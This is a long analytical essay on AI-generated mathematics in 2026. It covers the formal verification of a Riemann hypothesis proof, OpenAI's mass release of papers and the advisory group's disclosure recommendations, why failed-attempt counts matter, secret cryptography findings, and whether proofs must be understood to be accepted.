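The length of a formal proof has little to do with how much anyone should trust it. Alpöge's code is longer than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but outsiders could check it more easily because they could download the export and had faster checkers. Generations of mathematicians have worked on the classification of finite simple groups, yet its formal version depends on 5,600 lines of definitions that people still need to read. The statements of all five theorems in Alpöge's release take up about twenty lines.

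### What people still have to trust

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore established by any ordinary standard of mathematical certainty, and much more securely than most published theorems. Someone who accepts it without reading the proof still relies on several things, some more than others.

One assumption is that set theory with its additional axioms is consistent. If it were not, much of ordinary mathematics would be in doubt along with the Riemann hypothesis. Another is that the checkers, compilers and computers worked properly. Several programs in different languages, running on different people's machines, would all have had to fail in ways that supported the same false conclusion. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero", which seems fair.

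People still have to judge what the statement means. Its twenty or so lines use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere, and those definitions rely on others. Mathlib's reviewers have read them, and mathematicians have used them to prove many familiar facts, such as the location of the trivial zeros. A badly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have made some of those facts impossible to prove. Definitions can also change between versions of the library. Sernau's shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib than Alpöge's, and Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differed. He noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions of the statement were equivalent, although the top-level definitions were the same.

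None of these checks explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a text that gives people no insight is not a proof. Whether or not the code is a proof, it leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true.

The next generation of proofs may be harder for the tools to check. De Moura mentions a Lean project that already exceeds 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. Independent kernels currently recheck an entire export, which de Moura says will not work at that size. The Lean FRO is developing more compact exports and ways to recheck only what has changed. People would also have to review the definitions in a new library of that kind, and a faster kernel would not shorten that review.

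## What should an AI laboratory disclose when it announces a result?

Outsiders could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours because Levent Alpöge had released all of it. AI laboratories have often released much less when announcing results. An announcement usually claims both that a theorem is true and that a model found the proof cheaply or with little help. A complete proof can settle whether the theorem is true, but to judge the claim about the model, readers also need to know what was already in the literature, what people contributed and how many other problems the model failed to solve.

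### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom began to catalogue on a website in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them still unsolved.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them, and Bloom had listed them as open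 only because he did not know about those papers. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim, and Weil deleted his post.

Sébastien Bubeck, also at OpenAI, later wrote that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion". In an explanation that the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes, Bubeck says he was excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers navigate existing work, not about AI making discoveries on its own.

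Finding a forgotten solution is useful to mathematicians working on the problem, but it was a mistake to describe a literature search as a discovery. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it concerned specific problems on a public list that he maintained. If OpenAI had not identified the problems, he could not have checked the claim.

### From ten results to 722 papers

OpenAI's claims in 2026 were much stronger, but its announcements still left gaps. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published at the start of August, presented ten new results by an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra, each with a Lean proof. It gave the cost of the computation as roughly $2,000 but did not make clear whether this was for each result or for all ten. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same name, took this to mean $2,000 for each result. He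 also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

According to Scientific American, the key step in one proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but OpenAI seemed to ignore this earlier work in its press release.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof in September was partly about what the model had seen. OpenAI said that it had heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It then set its model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related questions for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He says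 the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. The Lean proof cannot show whether OpenAI trained on the sessions, because it would be valid either way.

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not publish the proofs, so nobody outside the company could check them, and mathematicians working on an open problem could not tell whether it was among those claimed.

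By then OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI, 2026). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results. AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, and OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems a week later.

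*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis that the full proof superseded in November. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for it (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

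### How much a computer had checked

Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results, equivalent to about 42% of the papers. In November, Kevin Buzzard wrote on his Xena Project blog that 290 theorems had Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebraic question from 1960, without restrictions, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but someone who read only that the paper came with Lean code might think a computer had checked the conjecture.

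For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically run Buzzard's four tests for AI-generated Lean code, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. These 17 faulty papers are about 2% of the 722 released, but experts cannot have read them all in four days, so the true rate is probably higher. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

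A mistake in one paper can also affect others in the release. One 62-page paper addresses the version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and that no one had confirmed either.

### Repairing the papers

In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) judges the release by the standards that apply to any mathematician. Authors must explain which steps are new and which are well known, and journals send back papers that don't. Huiberts complains that OpenAI left out proper attribution, spread 372 results over 719 files (the 722 papers minus the three it withdrew) and included errors serious enough to justify retraction. No editor could send these papers back, however, because OpenAI had not submitted them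 to a journal.

Volunteers have taken on some of the work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to improve the papers in a shared online repository, and asked for reviewers in each field. The mathematician Terence Tao published their invitation on his blog. MathHelm (2026), also introduced on Tao's blog, is a place to discuss AI-generated papers.

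Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, had proposed a more general solution two weeks before the release. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, point out that a result is already known or certify that a proof appears correct. A result would gradually gain what Trombetti calls "collective mathematical confidence". The site would also record failures, so that other groups would not repeat the same unsuccessful search. As an experiment, Trombetti posted AI-generated papers on problems in group theory without checking every detail.

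These projects make it easier to correct a paper, but they cannot guarantee that anyone will read it. Volunteers will presumably start with the famous problems, so an obscure paper could keep a serious error for years. People also get little reward for spending a week repairing a proof that will never carry their name. Trombetti wants the site to record who checked and explained each proof, which might help if departments came to value such work when hiring.

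### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest is advice for laboratories that do so anyway. AGMAI based this advice on more than 600 survey replies and says that "a clear plurality" supported it. The advice may not reflect the views of most mathematicians, because the respondents chose to take part and a plurality can be less than half.

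If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual route of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its detailed recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that it had drawn on them for the October release:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
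|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently | Some citations incomplete; promised to improve them in future releases |
| Write up each proof like a normal mathematical paper | Papers that can be hard to understand; promised better exposition |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it explored alternatives |
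| For each result, name the model and give the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results; average computing time |
| Formalise proofs where possible and state clearly what remains unformalised | Lean code for about 42% of papers, with more to follow |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose them | About 4,000 problems attempted |
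| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI wants laboratories to do the literature search and the rewriting before release, since their models make both much easier. That seems fair, because otherwise hundreds of mathematicians would have to do by hand what the laboratory could have done once. A proper literature search would also have prevented the Erdős mistake. AGMAI accepts that models may not reach the standard expected of a human author, and says the laboratory should then pay for the remaining work.

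A neutral repository would give each paper a permanent identifier and record every change to it. GitHub records changes too, but the owner of a repository can delete it or rewrite its history. The recommendation on formal proofs includes supplying a challenge file for the program Comparator, which shows readers exactly which statement the code proves. OpenAI's repository has one for the paper on Lech's conjecture, but readers have to compare it with the paper to see that the code covers only the corollary.

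The prompts matter mainly for judging the model. If a mathematician at the laboratory suggested the decisive idea in a prompt, the proof is just as valid, but the model deserves less credit. Readers have the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so they can rarely tell whether this happened.

AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide which work to fund, so that laboratories do not direct the study of their own results. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since contributed to a Simons Foundation programme.

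### Why failed attempts matter

Without the attempt count, readers can badly misjudge a set of results. Suppose two laboratories each announce 105 solved problems. Neither has formal proofs, and both use a check that accepts every correct proof but also 5% of wrong ones.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 200 | 1,150 |
| Correct proofs | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong proofs | 100 | 1,100 |
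| Wrong proofs that pass the check | 5 | 55 |
| Results announced | 105 | 105 |
| Share of announced results that are true | 95% | 48% |

Nearly all of laboratory A's results are true and more than half of laboratory B's are false, even though their announcements look identical and the check is equally strict. The positive predictive value of a check is the share of claims passing it that are true. It depends on both how good the check is and how many wrong answers went into it.

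A reader who knew how many problems each laboratory had tried could at least see that B's results needed more scrutiny. To calculate the share of results that are true, the reader would also need to know how often wrong proofs pass and how often the model reports failure instead of writing a wrong proof.

If Lean rejects practically every wrong proof and someone has checked the statements, the number of attempts has almost no bearing on whether a formally proved result is true. The number matters most for the papers in OpenAI's release that have no Lean code. If the model had written a wrong proof every time it failed and OpenAI's checks had missed just 1% of them, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong.

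The number of problems attempted also affects how capable the model appears. According to Leech and colleagues, 372 results from about 4,000 problems is a success rate of about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, which is why AGMAI asks how the laboratory chose them.

OpenAI also said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If failures took as long as successes, the model used about 32 hours for every problem it solved. That is still very little for a research problem, but it is more than ten times the published figure.

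### A test with the problems fixed in advance

First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, shows how a laboratory announces results when it cannot choose which problems to report. Leading mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not published, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* covers OpenAI's attempt.

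The solutions were not in the literature, so a model could not succeed by finding an old paper, as GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems. The number of problems was also public from the start. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) includes the company's attempts at all ten, so readers could see the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI said at least five were probably correct. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company had been confident about another until experts judged it wrong. A laboratory that released only its successes might have dropped that proof without anyone knowing, or announced it and left others to find the mistake.

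First Proof had weaknesses too. With five successes in ten problems, the true success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model during the run, which makes it harder to say how much the model did alone. Unpublished problems are also scarce, because each one requires some original research by a mathematician and is useless for testing once the solution is public.

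Unsolved problems are easier to find, and a fixed list of them would also prevent selection. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from Erdős problems to "add some rigor" to claims about solving them. However, nobody knows the answers in advance, so someone has to check every proof and search the literature for earlier solutions.

### The laboratories' case

OpenAI disagrees with AGMAI mainly over whether to test unreleased models at all. The company argues that it has to evaluate them on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and says it is working towards releasing the model behind the October results. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" for ignoring AGMAI's central request.

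TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians question whether they can build on the papers without access to the model. This worry seems overstated for the theorems, since anyone can check and use a proof without knowing how its author found it. The objection is much stronger against claims about the model's abilities, because outsiders cannot test those claims by rerunning the model.

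OpenAI could give a stronger argument than it does for testing unreleased models on hard mathematics. Without such tests, a company would not know before releasing a model whether the public could use it to break encryption. AGMAI's request would be easier to accept if AGMAI distinguished between testing a model privately and using famous open problems to promote the model.

OpenAI can also defend the papers' lack of polish by pointing out that AGMAI had asked for quick release. Bringing 722 papers to the standard of a good journal might have taken months, and other researchers had started to build on the zeta function result within days. But speed is a poor excuse for the missing citations, because a model could have searched for them before release.

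Leaving out failed attempts can mislead readers much more when a result comes from a model than when it comes from a mathematician. Mathematicians don't publish their attempt counts, and nobody expects them to. But a person can seriously attempt only a few dozen hard problems in a career, and so has limited room to report only successes, while a model can attempt thousands in weeks.

### When the details are secret

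All of these recommendations assume that a laboratory can publish the proof. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a finding but would not publish the proof. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

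The discovery has some outside confirmation. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said that it concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. Both companies have also moved their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they believe the finding.

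An outsider can reasonably conclude that the weaknesses probably exist, but would find it much harder to judge how serious they are, because that depends on which algorithms they affect and how much computing an attack would take. The British agency's confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' word, since the agency has no models to sell. But the confirmation followed a briefing from the US government, so it is not equivalent to an independent discovery. The finding has had some validation, but cryptographers cannot accept it in the usual sense because they have nothing to check for mistakes or build on.

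Anthropic had handled another set of cryptographic results very differently five days earlier. It published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new standards. An internal Claude model had written the papers, and Lean had checked their proofs. One paper describes an attack that a quantum computer could use on certain lattice problems. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

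The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a formula of this kind might give 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰⁰ for an exponential one. Lean can confirm a theorem about this growth, but it cannot establish whether the attack threatens keys in use. That depends on whether the standards rely on the affected problems and on how much computation an attack needs at realistic sizes.

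The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards in question. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the US agency that sets them, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

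Outsiders can therefore be almost certain that the lattice theorems are true, once someone has checked the formal statements. Their conclusion that the standards are safe rests on expert judgement, but any cryptographer can read the same papers and disagree. Nobody outside the briefings can examine the evidence for the December findings in this way.

### Proving something without revealing it

Cryptography offers two ways to make a secret claim more credible. The simpler is a commitment, in which the laboratory adds a long random number to its paper, computes a short digital fingerprint of the two together and publishes only the fingerprint. When it later releases the paper and the number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. Until then, the random number prevents people from testing guesses about the paper's contents against the fingerprint.

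A commitment shows that the laboratory had that exact document on that date, but not that the proof in it is correct. The commitment would still help to settle later disputes about priority and stop the laboratory from quietly changing its claim. Commitments could also make attempt counts more reliable. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its list of 4,000 problems before starting, it could have revealed the list afterwards and shown that it had not left out any failures. It would have had to register each list publicly, because otherwise it could have committed to several and revealed only the one with the best results.

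A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose a laboratory says it can break a particular encryption system. A tester flips a coin 20 times, encrypts "heads" or "tails" each time, and sends the laboratory the encrypted messages to decode. Someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score is strong evidence that the laboratory can break the system. The tester learns nothing about the method. The test needs a safeguard against a dishonest tester, who could slip in a stranger's encrypted message and have the laboratory decode it.

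Such a demonstration works only if the attack is practical. The companies say their attack poses no immediate threat, which may mean it would take too much computing to run on real keys. They could still demonstrate it on much smaller keys if it beats the best known methods at that size, but a method that works on small keys may not scale up as its inventors predict.

The alternative is to prove the mathematics itself in zero knowledge. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any claim with an efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. A laboratory could therefore in principle show that Lean accepts its proof without revealing the proof, though this would take far more computing than running Lean.

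People would still have to read the statement of the theorem, which might give away the secret. Knowing that a particular algorithm has a weakness tells attackers where to look, even if they do not know what the weakness is. A laboratory could prove something vaguer, such as that at least one of ten named algorithms is weaker than people believed. Outsiders would then have good evidence that the weakness was real, but the people who run a bank's systems would still not know whether to replace the algorithm they use.

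## Must someone understand a result before it is accepted?

The December findings in cryptography are hard to accept because the evidence is secret. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public and computers have checked it, but even Levent Alpöge, who released it, had not mastered large parts of the argument.

The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has offered $1 million each since 2000. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December 2026. It called the news a moment of "enormous historic significance", but warned that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

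### What the prize rules require

The word "required" is surprising, because the prize rules never mention understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board adopted in 2018, sets four conditions for a solution:

1. A qualifying outlet has published it, which normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
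3. It has gained general acceptance among mathematicians around the world.
4. It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

A solution that meets these conditions may then go to a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. If a journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, a prize could be awarded in January 2029 at the earliest.

The rules don't mention formal proof either. The institute expects experts to review and verify the paper, and it excludes supplementary material from the author, so a four-page note with an archive of Lean code would probably not qualify. But the institute may relax its conditions on the journal if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and a successful check in Lean is about as good a reason as an expert could have to give that advice.

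Understanding is relevant to the condition about general acceptance. In its December statement, the Clay Mathematics Institute describes the principles behind the rules as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The rules list more superficial signs of acceptance, such as independent publications about the solution, conferences that discuss it and awards that recognise it. A proof might well attract all of these even if nobody could explain it.

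The Clay Mathematics Institute interprets its own rules, so it is free to insist on understanding. But nobody could have learned of this requirement from the 2018 text, which the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* describes as complete. The matter also seems less settled than the statement suggests. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided".

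The rules allow the institute to give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or award nothing. Any "person" is eligible except the institute's board members, advisers and certain others with financial ties to it. An AI system is not a legal person, so it is ineligible. A company might qualify, since the American tax law cited in the rules also counts corporations as persons, but the provision for heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind. Alpöge would be eligible as a human solver. He says he supplied the initial strategic vision during about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

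### The Navier–Stokes prize

The institute had faced a similar case in September, when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The official description of that problem contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no external force always keeps moving smoothly. Statements C and D say that the motion can break down under some smooth external force. OpenAI says its system proved C and D by constructing an example in which a fluid starts at rest and spirals inward, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This does not decide whether the motion can break down without an external force, but the problem can be settled without answering that question.

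The Clay Mathematics Institute was cautious even though Lean had checked the proof. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried".

OpenAI says that it does not intend to claim the prize, but the rules have no procedure for claiming one. The institute accepts no submissions, monitors the field itself and decides whether to act, so it could give this prize to somebody else. Under the rules, it must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the people who published them in the award. theHigherGeometer imagines the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on the grounds that their research programme led to the result.

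Credit for solving a Millennium problem has been disputed before. The Poincaré conjecture was the only one solved before 2026, and Grigori Perelman, who solved it, declined the prize money partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had used. The Navier–Stokes case is more complicated. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Daily Baltic reports that those mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts in the subject. Willison notes that when OpenAI offered to let Tristan Buckmaster write up the result, it ruled out Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

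### Two earlier proofs that people could not fully check

Computers have strained the link between proof and understanding before. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it by considering the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They showed that any such map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over 1,000 hours confirming that each arrangement could be replaced by a simpler one. The replacement would give a smaller map that also needed five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

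No person could repeat by hand the computer's work in the proof of the four colour theorem, and many mathematicians disliked the proof, but they accepted it. The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the original proof, gave up and wrote their own, which needed only 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Both later proofs still relied on a computer.

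The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005. Hales had already started a formal proof to remove the remaining doubt, and he and his colleagues finished it in 2014.

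Both cases show that mathematicians will accept a theorem even if no person has checked every step. They are less helpful as precedents for accepting a theorem whose overall argument is obscure, because Appel, Haken and Hales could explain the overall argument of their proofs, and the doubts were about the details. Computers have confirmed the details of the Riemann proof, but people are still working out its overall argument.

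### Does a proof have to explain?

Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, takes a stricter view than most. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), he says that the Riemann hypothesis is "verified" but avoids calling it proven, because for him a theorem has to be something that people can understand and explain in a lecture. The case for making acceptance depend on understanding goes roughly as follows:

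1. A proof should explain why a theorem is true as well as certify that it is.
2. Mathematicians cannot generalise or correct a proof that nobody has read.
3. Prizes and other honours reward insight.
4. Therefore, mathematicians should not accept a result until someone understands it.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the rival definition of a proof, which David Hilbert formulated about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones of the form "A" and "if A, then B". This definition doesn't require anyone to read the proof. Nesterov compares proofs to software, noting that people happily use a chess program that beats grandmasters even though nobody can say what insight it has into the game. But Nesterov also calls the idea that mathematics worked by Hilbert's definition "a convenient lie", because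 mathematicians never submitted papers written that way.

Premise 1 therefore fairly describes what mathematicians have wanted from proofs. It shows that a proof without an explanation lacks something valuable, but not that its conclusion is in doubt. Sarnak doesn't suggest that the Riemann hypothesis might be false. His disagreement with people who call it proved is partly about who should get to use the word "theorem", and he worries that companies will end up deciding this because only they have the machines.

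On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which starts from a similar view of what mathematics is for. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. It used to be a good proxy because anyone who solved a problem that had defeated everyone for a century almost certainly had to find a new idea and could usually explain it. Once a model can supply a solution without an explanation, the number of solved problems no longer measures understanding.

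András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, is unconvinced by arguments of this kind. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he observes that mathematicians themselves long valued solving old problems above building theories, and awarded prizes and space in the best journals accordingly. He also thinks that most solved problems lead to deeper questions, and he questions how important a goal was if reaching it does damage.

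Juhász has a point about the profession's habits, but those habits don't refute the medallists, since a popular proxy can still stop working. The medallists' statement is a good reason not to measure progress by the number of problems solved, but it isn't a reason to reject a particular solution that a computer has checked.

### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

One of the two worries in Premise 2 is about correcting errors. This worry is serious for papers without formal proofs, like most of those in OpenAI's October release, because a reader has to understand a faulty argument to repair it. It is much less serious when Lean has verified the whole proof and people have read the statement it proves.

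The worry about generalisation applies even to a perfect proof. Mathematicians would like to extend the Riemann hypothesis to many other functions, and to do that they need to know which features of the zeta function the proof uses. They can't learn this from the theorem alone. An AI system might prove the generalisation too, but nobody would understand that proof either.

A great deal of mathematics needs only the theorem, however. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657,

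|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a function that a computer can evaluate easily. There are about 4.36 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, too many to ever count one by one. According to Schoenfeld's formula, li(10¹⁰⁰) differs from the true number by less than 10⁵¹, so it is correct to about 46 digits. Until November, this result depended on assuming the hypothesis. That assumption is now unnecessary, and mathematicians can use the formula without reading Alpöge's code.

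Juhász argues that if AI could find a cure for cancer within weeks, it would be strange for researchers to object that the human process of running experiments, and the understanding they gain from it, is what really matters. He is arguing against the proposal to keep AI away from certain problems, but his example also counts against waiting for an explanation before using a result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

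Medicine can test a drug without knowing its mechanism, and a proof checker can similarly verify a proof that no one understands. But Juhász's argument assumes that AI systems will produce proofs that people can read, and then study and generalise. He is right that understanding can follow from such proofs, but it is less certain to follow from millions of lines of uncommented code.

Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics: to discover fundamental truths, to form part of human culture, to provide tools for applications and to develop people's ability to think. A theorem that has been checked but not explained can serve as a tool immediately. It also adds a truth, though they think even the search for truth should expand human understanding and not just produce more theorems. It does little for culture or education until somebody can teach it. Etingof and Gerovitch expect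 society to keep needing mathematicians as interpreters even if AI makes most of the discoveries.

Premise 3 is largely true of the Millennium Prizes. The institute says that it wanted the problems to deepen human understanding, as well as to show the public that mathematics is unfinished and to recognise historic achievements. But the premise is about honours, and a theorem can be true and useful even if nobody deserves a prize for it. The argument makes a good case for putting effort into understanding AI-generated proofs, but it doesn't show that mathematicians should refuse to use them until they understand them.

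### How understanding arrives

Mathematicians usually come to understand an important proof while checking it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, contrasts Alpöge's release with the months that normally follow the announcement of a significant proof, when referees have to understand the argument and others give seminars about it and simplify it. If a computer checks the proof in a day, one of the main reasons for this work disappears.

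The history of matrix multiplication shows that other reasons remain. Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly, for example to draw graphics or run neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, which reduced that factor to 5.2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, which reduces it to 4.8. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the result again themselves.

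A re-proof does more than a second run of a proof checker. To write one, researchers have to work out which steps are essential, and they often find that they can drop or replace the rest, as Robertson and colleagues did with two-thirds of the map arrangements. Other people can then learn the method from an account that does not depend on the company's text. A re-proof does not guarantee that the researchers understand the argument, because they could have asked another model to write it. Sarnak's test of whether someone can explain the argument in a lecture would help to show whether they do.

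In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. People can study a faster method by working through it on small examples, but they can't do this with a claim that no better method exists. The formal proof in Lean is strong evidence that the claim is true, but researchers who had expected the exponent to be 2 will still want to know why it can't be lower than 2.25.

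The process can take years with a human proof, as it did with Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. He posted three terse preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Three teams of mathematicians then spent several years writing out the argument in full, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. Much of that effort went into checking that the proof was correct, which is no longer necessary for the Riemann hypothesis.

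Work on understanding the Riemann proof has begun. Luke Sernau's shorter version gives people far less to read. On 1 December, eleven days after the release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The size of the audience suggests that many people will try to understand the argument, though one lecture does not mean that anyone has mastered it. An obscure theorem from OpenAI's October release may never attract anyone willing to do the same.

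### Truth, reliance and reward

People who argue about whether to "accept" an AI-generated proof are often discussing different decisions. One is whether the result is true, which a reliable check can settle before anyone understands the proof.

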